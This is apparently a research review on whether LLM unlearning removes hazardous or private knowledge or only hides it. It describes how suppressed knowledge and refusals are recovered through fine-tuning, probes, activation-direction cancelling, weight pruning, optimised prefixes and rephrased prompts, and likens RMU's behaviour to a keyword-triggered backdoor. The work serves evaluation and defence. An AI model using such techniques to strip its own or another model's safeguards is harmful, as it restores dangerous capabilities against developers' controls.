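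Questions about the forgotten authors can contain their names, as the published example does, yet the model still could not produce those names when asked. Questions about other authors contain none of the missing names, so they cannot have taught the model those names. The unlearned model seems to have lost mainly the ability to complete a certain form of sentence. Fine-tuning restored that ability, and the names came back with it. The character-by-character measure is a crude guide to sentence structure, but Yoon and colleagues also found that the unlearned model represented the similarly worded questions more like the test questions, and that these questions changed the weights in more similar directions.

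They therefore paraphrased the forget set into many different sentence structures before unlearning, so that the training could not succeed by blocking only one of them. Benign relearning then recovered less, the unlearning took fewer steps, and the model lost less of its general ability. The remedy changed the forget-set data but not the unlearning objective. As with the safety recovery examples that made refusals more durable, better training data added some resistance even though the method was still suppression.

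### Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning may have created some of what these experiments seemed to recover, so researchers have also looked for the knowledge without retraining the model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for knowledge that had survived unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual test, yet 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the results in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

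Shone and Dunlap also traced how the methods hid the answers. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be outweighed near the output. Neurons that are active on every kind of text had become 3 to 50 times as active as before, or hundreds of times as active under TAR. Other methods, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, worked more like a hidden trigger, with cybersecurity text setting off a disturbance that interfered with the model's later computation. RMU's forget loss trains for a very similar effect.

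For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disturbance lay mostly along one direction in activation space. Cancelling that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also put some of the correct answers back in first place. The reset requires the original model, so an outsider with only the unlearned model could not do it. The result is persuasive as a diagnosis because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold all the missing facts. The facts were presumably elsewhere in the network, and those neurons were blocking them.

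Reisizadeh and colleagues start from a mathematical argument that a model's activations can contain information that is completely absent from its output. At its final step, a language model turns its activations R into a score for every token in its vocabulary by computing W·R + b, where W and b are fixed weights. It then converts the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a sensitive fact S shifts the activations along some direction v, and a shift along v raises every token's score by the same amount. The probabilities then don't change, so someone who reads R can learn about S, but someone who reads only the output can't.

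Their theorem covers the imperfect case too. Let ε measure how far a unit step along v departs from raising all the scores equally. Let μ be the average position of the activations along v for each value of S, and τ² the variance of the random noise around that average. If Z is the next token and C is the text so far, then

information about S in the output: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information about S in the activations: I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

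where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and N(μ), called entropy power, is a measure of how spread out μ is. Because ε appears only in the first line, training can shrink it to zero and silence the output without reducing the information in the activations. The proof assumes well-behaved noise that is independent of the fact and the text. It establishes that such hiding is possible, and only an experiment can show whether unlearning methods do it.

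They attached a new output step to each layer of an unlearned model in turn and, keeping the model's own weights fixed, trained it to write the forgotten answers directly from that layer's activations. They trained these probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. Earlier probes mostly chose between a few given answers, while these wrote out the answer, which is harder to get right by chance.

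The probes recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than the models' own outputs on all three benchmarks, although not for every method on TOFU. MUSE-News tests whether a model has forgotten a set of news articles. The correct answer to one of its questions, about the year of a party, was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a more robust variant of NPO answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. For all three models, a probe three layers below the output produced 2005.

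The results on the biology part of WMDP count against RMU in particular. RMU looked best on the multiple-choice test, scoring 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and Li and colleagues had found that it held up well against linear probes. But the writing probes recovered considerably more hazardous knowledge from it than its multiple-choice score would suggest. Models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO wrote answers that scored almost zero for hazardous content, but probes still recovered a substantial amount from their hidden layers.

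The strength of this evidence depends on how much the probes learned from their own training. Reisizadeh and colleagues call them lightweight, but the output step of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has about 130 million weights, and they trained it on most of the forget set. TOFU includes several questions about the same author, so training on some may help a probe guess others. A more demanding comparison would use the same probe on a model that had never read the forgotten material. They instead compared the probe results with the original model and with the unlearned model's own output. These comparisons show a gap between the hidden layers and the output, but not how much of that gap comes from retained knowledge.

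### Changing the question

Ordinary users have no access to a model's activations, so the most practical question is whether they can recover unlearned knowledge by rewording a prompt. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this. Microsoft Research presented the study to a wider audience in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

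Gupta and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU, then used four methods to make it unlearn two authors: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO penalises the forbidden answers as NPO does, but also rewards plausible alternatives. A second language model rewrote each of 40 questions in eight styles, such as role-play, an appeal to authority, a hypothetical, or a sentence to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. They counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

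Their usual measure, forget quality, compares a model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model never trained on that set. The best possible score is 1.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery, average of eight styles | Recovery, multiple choice | Recovery, sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
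| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Average recovery was 87.5% before unlearning, so by this measure the four methods had removed very little. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test, but the facts it was meant to remove were still recovered about three-quarters of the time.

AltPO is the most interesting case for the argument about suppression because it gives the model something else to say, which pure suppression does not. Yet it did no better than NPO. A plausible false answer about an invented author is very different from a reason or a value, but if brittleness came simply from removing the old answer without replacing it, supplying a replacement should have helped.

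The recovery rates should be discounted somewhat. When a person checked ten responses without seeing the automatic scores, they agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. In two of the other three, the automatic judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a recovery. In the study's showcase example, the model "recovers" Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a reader could guess from the surname. A model that had never read about these authors would presumably also score above zero, so its rate would be a better baseline than zero. The "direct" style, one of the plainer ways of asking, also succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the difference between forget quality, which compares statistical behaviour, and a judge who reads the answers, and the clever wording may add rather little.

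When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, only 2.95% of the responses shared enough wording with the correct answer to count as a leak. The rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The team scored these responses by shared wording instead of using the judge, so the results aren't directly comparable with the others. They do suggest that not every change to a question brings back the forgotten facts.

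TOFU also differs from the case that matters most for safety, which is removing hazardous knowledge. TOFU's facts are harmless, and the models learned them during fine-tuning, shortly before researchers tried to remove them, whereas hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining. This difference may make TOFU a harder or an easier test. But it counts slightly against the view that a change is fragile just because it was made late in training, since these facts were also learned late and survived the attempt to remove them.

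### Where RMU holds up

The evidence on RMU is more mixed than its TOFU results suggest. A 2025 comparison of unlearning methods found it robust to prompts that defeated another method. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers with benign relearning, but they could not get it to complete sentences from the forgotten text to any useful degree. Relearning was also much less effective when they did not know which layer RMU had altered.

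RMU probably did poorly on TOFU partly because it had not fully passed the ordinary test there. Its forget quality was only 0.765, and 0.466 when the forget set grew to ten authors. RMU was also designed to disrupt a whole field of hazardous material, which is a different task from removing two invented biographies from among two hundred similar ones. Recovering those biographies with prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how RMU handles virology.

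The table combines these results with those of Reisizadeh and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models directly on part of the forget set.

| Method | Ordinary test | Changed questions | Probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | Pass on written WMDP answers | Not in the TOFU comparison | Gradient difference fails | Fail on related text |
| NPO | Passes on TOFU, but scores well above chance on WMDP biology | Fails on TOFU | Fails | Fails on related text |
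| SimNPO | Passes on TOFU, but scores well above chance on WMDP biology | Fails on TOFU | Fails | Fails on part of the forget set |
| RMU | Close to passing on WMDP biology, weaker on TOFU | Fails on TOFU, passes in the 2025 comparison | Passes linear probes, fails writing probes | Fails on multiple choice, passes on sentence completion |

RMU's results depend on the format of the test. After benign relearning, its multiple-choice answers came back but its sentence completions did not. But when questions on TOFU were changed, answers were easiest to recover through completion and hardest through multiple choice. A developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that the knowledge was gone or that it was recoverable. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation yet reliably separates suppressed behaviour from real forgetting.

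Even a more powerful test can leave it unclear whether a model has retained the unlearned knowledge. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined attacks that optimise a model's numerical inputs directly, without restricting them to real words, and found that they can make a model produce any information. An answer obtained this way may therefore have come from the attack rather than from knowledge left in the model. For much the same reason, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that tests add as little information to the model as possible.

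Fine-tuning on the forget set itself breaks that rule. Reisizadeh and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model unlearn the MUSE-News forget set, then trained it for 75 steps on a small part of that set. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 22.5 to 73.2. The score before unlearning was only 56.3, so the model must have learned at least some of the text from the new training.

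## Was the knowledge hidden, or was it learned again?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it the material from scratch, and single facts are especially quick to teach. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small model invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten them. The model relearned the original facts about 0.7 of a training update sooner than if it had seen the same names and answers but never together. A new fact took only about four updates to learn, so the saving was about 18%.

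This was ordinary forgetting, not unlearning. But if a model can learn a fact from scratch in four updates, training it on the forgotten facts themselves gives little evidence about whether it still had them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a precise meaning. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, then the final weights would have been the same had the answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

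I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information between them. Deeb and Roger estimate this by trying to recover the answers without supplying them.

### Controls for new learning

Researchers can fine-tune the model on facts that are independent of the ones they test, or on text about an unrelated subject, so that the training data contain none of the answers. They can also measure how much the fine-tuning itself teaches by applying it to a model that never saw the forgotten material and seeing how much that model improves.

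The never-taught model is useful because it can reveal unexpected gains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an experiment with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU. The experimenters turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although they expected no transfer between facts about different invented people. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact.

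Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, built this control into their measure of recovery. They fine-tuned unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten TOFU authors and tested them on other forgotten authors. They gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been trained on any of these authors. They counted an answer as revived if it had been poor before fine-tuning and then reached at least half the original model's score for matching the correct wording. They then subtracted the revival rate of the model that had never been trained on the authors from the unlearned model's rate.

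The researchers also looked for the authors' names in the models' hidden layers before fine-tuning. In 73% of 398 unlearned models, the names were significantly easier to find than in the never-taught model. Models in which the names were easier to find recovered faster and more fully during fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning was only teaching the facts again. However, the measure could not predict which facts would return.

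For knowledge from pretraining, a never-taught model rarely exists, because making one means repeating the pretraining without the material. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on unrelated text is a control that takes less compute. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that can't have taught them virology. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology part of WMDP. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5% after the fine-tuning, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell slightly.

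The same experiment also shows that fine-tuning on unrelated text can give misleading results. After fine-tuning, a model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP, but also from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU. Unlearning had damaged the whole model, and fine-tuning may mainly have repaired its ability to answer questions. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, call some unlearning updates "globally destructive" because they disturb the model's handling of general text about as much as its handling of the target subject. In such a model, a low WMDP score and a rise after fine-tuning are both weak evidence about whether the knowledge was forgotten or hidden.

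Rankings of methods can also change between experiments. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of the same Llama model on unrelated tasks, including GSM8K. In their multiple-choice results, RMU's unlearning held up better than NPO's, whereas in the 2026 experiment RMU regained 41 points and NPO 22. The unlearned models and training settings differed, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general.

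### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's design uses independent facts:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If unlearning removed the facts, the model can't get the last fifth of them from its weights or from the new data. But if unlearning only blocked access to the facts, restoring access to most of them may also restore it to the rest. Yoon and colleagues saw something similar on TOFU, where questions about other authors brought back the forgotten names.

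Deeb and Roger used four datasets, training on 628 facts and testing on 157 each time.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | How they limited overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Each date is a separate fact |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | Pretraining | Training and test questions come from different groups of subjects |
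| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Strict filtering left 785 of 3,260 questions |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | The years are random |

The researchers worked mainly with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. For the last method, they wrote a statement for every wrong option and trained the model on them. All the unlearning used plain sentences, while the later fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

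For every method and all three datasets of pretrained facts, the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong on Years that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered the forgotten dates.

Like AltPO, training on incorrect answers gives the model something else to write, but this again did not clearly protect against the correct answers returning. The method initially lowered accuracy less than the others did, and the correct answers still returned.

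The results for Random Birthdays were different. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the model recovered to less than 35% of the original's accuracy, so its own accuracy must have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so there is little sign that the unlearned knowledge came back. Recovery remained high only after RMU.

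Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can reverse, much as Jain and colleagues observed in small models. That would fit the late-timing and inherited-weights explanations of brittleness, since a late change can cancel another late change more easily than it can remove what pretraining put into the weights. However, this evidence comes from a single dataset of isolated facts. TOFU's facts were also learned late, and many of them came back, perhaps because TOFU includes a set of related facts about each author.

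The birthday result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different years of birth, and fine-tuning recovered the information after unlearning. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers.

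This raises a doubt about the pretrained facts, for which there was no never-taught model. The training and test questions may still overlap, or they may share patterns like those in TOFU. But such patterns would have to be very strong to bring every method close to the original accuracy. The MMLU result is reassuring, because knowing the answers in one group of subjects should help little with another.

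Deeb and Roger also tested whether their method could find knowledge they knew was present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. To make the hiding selective, they required the model to keep answering questions about other birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

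A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret than a success. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some would not expose the rest. The test also can't assess the unlearning of skills such as programming, because they don't divide neatly into independent facts.

### How much came back?

A ratio of accuracies makes recovery look larger than it is, because a model with no knowledge still scores above zero. If the original model scored 64%, a model that guessed among four options would already have 39% of its accuracy. A better measure counts only the accuracy that unlearning took away:

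recovered share = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).

In an invented example, a model scores 64% originally, 30% after unlearning and 58% after relearning. It lost 34 points and regained 28, so the recovered share is 28/34, or 82%. The ratio of relearned to original accuracy would be 58/64, or 91%.

Now suppose a never-taught control gains 6 points from the same data. Subtracting those points leaves 22/34, or 65%. This assumes that new learning helped both models equally. If the unlearned model still had some of the facts the control learned, it had less to gain from being taught them, and 65% is too low. If unlearning made the model learn faster, 65% may be too high. Rosati and colleagues' one-step model shows that this faster learning is at least mathematically possible.

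The recovered share may fall short of 100% even when all the knowledge remains. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with the frozen layers, the share was (83 − 35)/(98 − 35), or 76%, although the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. So a share of 76% doesn't mean that unlearning removed the other 24% of the knowledge.

The score before relearning also matters. If unlearning lowers a score only from 64% to 60%, and relearning raises it to 63%, the recovered share is 75%, but the recovery is only three percentage points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem by saving each model at many stages of unlearning, running Deeb and Roger's test on every saved version, and comparing methods at nearly equal scores before relearning.

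Even complete removal of the knowledge may leave accuracy above the 25% expected by chance. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that someone has to invent the wrong options when turning ordinary text into multiple-choice questions. Accuracy presumably stays above chance because a model can rule out an implausible option without knowing the right one.

Another approach measures how much a model learns along the way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the model's error on each of n training examples just before it trains on that example, then subtract the error it would still make on n new examples at the end:

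excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the error on example i and L is the final model's average error on new examples. Expressed in bits, the result estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data. If the training answers are random, it is close to zero, however long the training lasts.

When an ability is already present, a few examples may be enough to show the model which ability to use, and each further example adds less. When the ability is new, the information gained per example may rise at first, as the model assembles the pieces it needs. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed for a new task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Their evidence comes from arithmetic and reasoning, so we don't yet know whether the method can distinguish unlearned knowledge from absent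 knowledge. They warn that learning the answer format can distort the early measurements, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### What multiple-choice scores miss

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three, which it may do without being able to state or explain the answer. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to similarly low values. The model's wrong choices therefore reflected a general suppression of the letters, and a small later change could presumably make the right letter the most probable again. When asked to write an answer about the risks of synthesising viruses, the same model repeated a meaningless string.

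The result can also depend on how researchers score the model's answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* used two measures, the probability of each option's letter and the average probability of its text. After fine-tuning, unlearned models recovered their original accuracy on WMDP biology by the first measure but not by the second. The gap was widest for NPO. An optimised prompt gave 53.9% accuracy when scored by letter probability and 26.3% when scored by what the model wrote.

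In the 2026 experiment on six Llama models, before trying GSM8K, the researcher cancelled a direction in the models' activations. This raised WMDP biology accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of it. The researcher then had the models write out responses to a small sample of questions and judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine.

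| Model and answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text does not support the answer | Text contradicts the answer or is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered answers | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, answers correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, recovered answers | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, answers correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The answers that were correct throughout are the fairer comparison. Unlearning had left both models poor at explaining even the answers they still got right, so 40% should be compared with 63%, and 47% with 60%. The multiple-choice scores overstated recovery, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Incoherent reasoning doesn't prove that a fact is missing, because a damaged model may retain a fact it can't explain.

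Sometimes a model has learned features of the test rather than the knowledge being tested. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments on models that handle both images and text. On the questions chosen for forgetting, the original models scored 18 to 21 points higher than models retrained without those questions. Changing the order of the answer options shrank the gap to between 5 and 11 points, so much of the apparent knowledge had depended on that order. The unlearned models answered altered versions of the forgotten questions correctly about as often as the retrained models did. These experiments therefore found no sign of hidden knowledge.

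### Why refusals need a different measure

A model that refuses a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, as Arditi and colleagues' experiment showed. A multiple-choice test of knowledge can therefore miss the effect of refusal training altogether, so researchers instead count the harmful requests a model answers.

Fan and colleagues' results for rejection-based unlearning methods show how a test can miss knowledge that a model still has. These methods looked worse than the others on multiple-choice questions because the models still chose many of the right letters, but some of them looked much better on written answers. The original model's written answers contained the correct information 70% of the time, compared with 7% after one method that trains a model to say it doesn't know.

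Training a model to refuse may not lower its multiple-choice score at all. The recovered share is then undefined because its denominator is zero. Researchers could adapt the formula to the share of harmful requests answered, but the result would not be comparable with recovered knowledge. A model can answer a request badly and still count as fully compliant, while only correct answers count on a knowledge test. Compliance can also start near 0%, while multiple-choice accuracy starts near 25%.

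Counting training steps does not solve the problem, because undoing a refusal and recovering a fact may require different changes to the network. Fine-tuning may remove a refusal just by changing how the answer begins, while recovering a fact may require changes deeper in the network. If a model stops refusing after ten steps but takes fifty to recover knowledge, the difference may reflect what each task requires rather than how thoroughly the original training worked.

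A fairer comparison would have both models write answers to the same hazardous questions and count only the correct and usable ones, so refusals, wrong answers and nonsense would all score zero. The ceiling for both would be the number of correct answers the original model writes without safety training or unlearning. Researchers could also subtract whatever a model that was never taught the knowledge gained from the same fine-tuning.

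## Do refusal training and unlearning fail in the same way?

Łucki and colleagues compared refusal training with two unlearning methods on one model, using the same hazardous topics and test. All three failed under the same kinds of intervention, and refusal training held up better than one unlearning method and worse than the other. However, the more durable unlearning method trains the model in almost the same way as the refusal training did, which weakens the comparison.

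### Three protected versions of one model

The model was Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion weights. The experimenters used an RMU version released by the method's developers and made the other two versions themselves, one with NPO plus a retain-set term and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard technique for refusal training. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

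The preference pairs used multiple-choice questions that a GPT model wrote from the articles that come with WMDP. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct option. For questions from the retain set, the correct option was preferred and a refusal was rejected. This refusal training covered only the topics that the unlearning methods targeted, whereas developers usually train a model to refuse every kind of harmful request.

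Łucki and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, counting the option with the highest probability as the model's answer even if the model would have refused in conversation. The unprotected model scored 64.4%, compared with 29.9% after RMU, 29.5% after NPO and 27.9% after DPO, the refusal training. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, the unprotected model scored 58.1% and the RMU, NPO and DPO versions scored 57.1%, 52.1% and 49.7%, so refusal training did the most damage to other abilities.

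A model that has only learned to refuse would normally still rank the correct multiple-choice option first. DPO lowered the multiple-choice score here because the rejected answers in its training data were the correct options. This allows all three methods to be compared by the same score, but it also makes DPO an unusual kind of refusal training here.

Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set brought back most of the lost accuracy, raising RMU to 61.6%, NPO to 52.7% and DPO to 57.0%. Ten questions about ordinary biology can't have taught the model hundreds of hazardous answers. They were multiple-choice, though, so they may have helped partly by getting the model to answer with a letter again. All three versions recovered fully with 1,000 such examples.

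The table also includes the other interventions. The percentages in brackets are recovered shares, the proportion of the accuracy lost to the protection that was recovered.

| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
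| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |

RMU was the easiest to reverse in every row, and NPO the hardest. With 1,273 questions, chance can shift a score by nearly three percentage points either way, so any one of the smaller gaps between NPO and DPO could be due to chance. The order is consistent, but all five rows test the same three models, and another training run might have produced a different order.

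Inside the network, refusal also depends heavily on one direction in activation space, and Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning depends on specific directions too. When they cancelled a direction at each layer, the RMU version fully recovered the unlearned knowledge and kept its general knowledge. The NPO and DPO versions recovered less and lost some general knowledge, as their MMLU scores fell to 45.6% and 46.7%. Their protection seems harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

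The protections also depended on few weights: 0.9% for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Removing those weights raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by at least ten percentage points in each version.

Refusal training was sensitive to format, much as unlearning on TOFU was to sentence structure. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. One early DPO version, trained only on text with these markers, scored 28.7% on hazardous questions that had them and 46.8% on questions that didn't. Another, trained without the markers, scored higher on questions that had them. Łucki and colleagues therefore trained the final version on both formats.

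### Reading answers from the middle layers

The logit lens showed a clear difference between refusal training and unlearning. The lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores (logits), to the activations of an earlier layer. It needs no training, so unlike a trained probe, it can't learn the answers from examples.

In the unprotected model, the correct answers became readable at layer 19 of 32. The table gives each version's accuracy at its best layer.

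| Questions | Unprotected | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 42.7 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |

The paper's main text gives an even higher figure of 56% for DPO on biology. The refusal-trained model evidently still computed many of the right answers and then replaced them in its later layers. The NPO version did so less often, and the RMU version hardly at all.

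RMU was therefore the hardest version to read with the logit lens and the easiest to reverse. Both can be true because the lens shows whether the model has computed the answer to a particular question, not whether its weights could compute it under other conditions. RMU disrupts the computation at an early layer, so no answer forms for the lens to find. The later weights that would have produced the answer are still there, and they work again once the disruption is gone. A poor reading shows that the block comes early, but it is little evidence of how durable the block is.

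Refusal training and unlearning also respond differently to a prompt that includes the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues showed that a refusal-trained model often continues a harmful answer when given the first few tokens. When Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU version the beginnings of correct answers, it still produced nonsense. Paraphrasing and translation did not help much either.

Which method is safer therefore depends on what an attacker can do. RMU's developers assumed an attacker who could not see or change the weights, and in that case RMU has advantages over refusal training. But it was the weakest of the three methods against an attacker who has the weights.

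### Noise set off by a keyword

The best explanation of RMU's weakness comes from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal study of the same RMU model. It compared the model's activations on hazardous prompts with those of the original model. The activations were similar up to layer 8, where they diverged sharply and the RMU model's became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that the RMU model adds a large, meaningless vector, which they call "junk", whenever the context is hazardous. The later layers can't use the result, so the model writes gibberish.

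When they cancelled the junk, the model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They took the accuracy that did not return as a sign of deeper unlearning. In one example, the original model correctly named an influenza mutation that causes drug resistance, and the RMU model produced almost nothing but blank lines. With the junk cancelled, the RMU model answered fluently but incorrectly that no such mutation was known.

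They suggested that RMU might have changed neurons that once processed hazardous content so that they produce junk, which would destroy the neurons' original function. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Later results weaken the evidence for deep unlearning. Łucki and colleagues cancelled a separate direction at each layer instead of the same one throughout. Biology accuracy recovered to slightly above its original level, and cybersecurity accuracy reached 41.6%, compared with 42.6% before unlearning. Most of the knowledge that had seemed deeply removed was apparently still there, and the first intervention had failed to recover it. These scores come from multiple-choice questions, though, and a model that picks the right letter might still write the wrong answer about the influenza mutation.

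Łucki and colleagues also traced what sets off the noise. In one biology question, it began at the fragment "vir" in the word "virulence". From that token on, the activations at layer 7 were nearly all alike, regardless of the words. The trigger had little to do with the user's purpose. Asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and soon lapsed into nonsense. They suspect a feedback loop, in which a mildly sensitive word leads the model to write more sensitive words, which add more noise.

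Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They found that a single word from the forget set could disrupt an unlearned model's answer to an otherwise ordinary question. They argue that unlearning trains the model to associate such words with disruption, and so hides the knowledge without erasing it.

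They extend the account to NPO with a short calculation. Suppose that small random noise, with average zero and variance μ, shifts the activations for a piece of forget-set text. To a second-order approximation,

average error with noise ≈ error without noise + (μ/2) · C,

where C is the total curvature of the error, added up over all the dimensions of activation space. The first-order term disappears because the noise averages to zero. If the error curves upwards, C is positive and the noise makes the model worse at predicting the text, which is also what NPO trains for. They conclude that NPO acts like added noise.

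The calculation supports only a weaker claim, because it assumes small noise, while RMU pushes activations towards a large vector. It also shows only that noise raises the error, which other changes to a model could do too. The paper also supports the connection with an experiment, but the lens results suggest that NPO and RMU still differ in where they interrupt the computation.

### Is the ability gone or only blocked?

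Defenders of unlearning can reply that the two methods at least have different aims. On this view, refusal works like a classifier on top of an intact ability, so the model can answer any request that gets past the classifier. Unlearning tries to remove the ability itself, so the model should give no useful answer even to a harmful request that it fails to recognise as harmful.

The lens results and the failure of supplied openings fit this picture fairly well. The noise account does not, because an RMU model also has something like a classifier. When the model detects signs of a hazardous topic, it scrambles its own activations instead of writing a refusal, but it retains the ability to answer.

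Similar evidence exists for gradient ascent and related methods such as NPO. *SoK* describes an experiment with TOFU questions that the model was meant to forget, questions it was meant to retain, and questions it had never seen. If unlearning had worked as intended, the model should have treated the forgotten questions like the unseen ones. Instead, the retained and unseen questions stayed close together in activation space while the forgotten ones moved far away. The separation tended to be larger when unlearning was more effective. The model had learned to recognise the questions it was supposed to have forgotten and to answer them badly.

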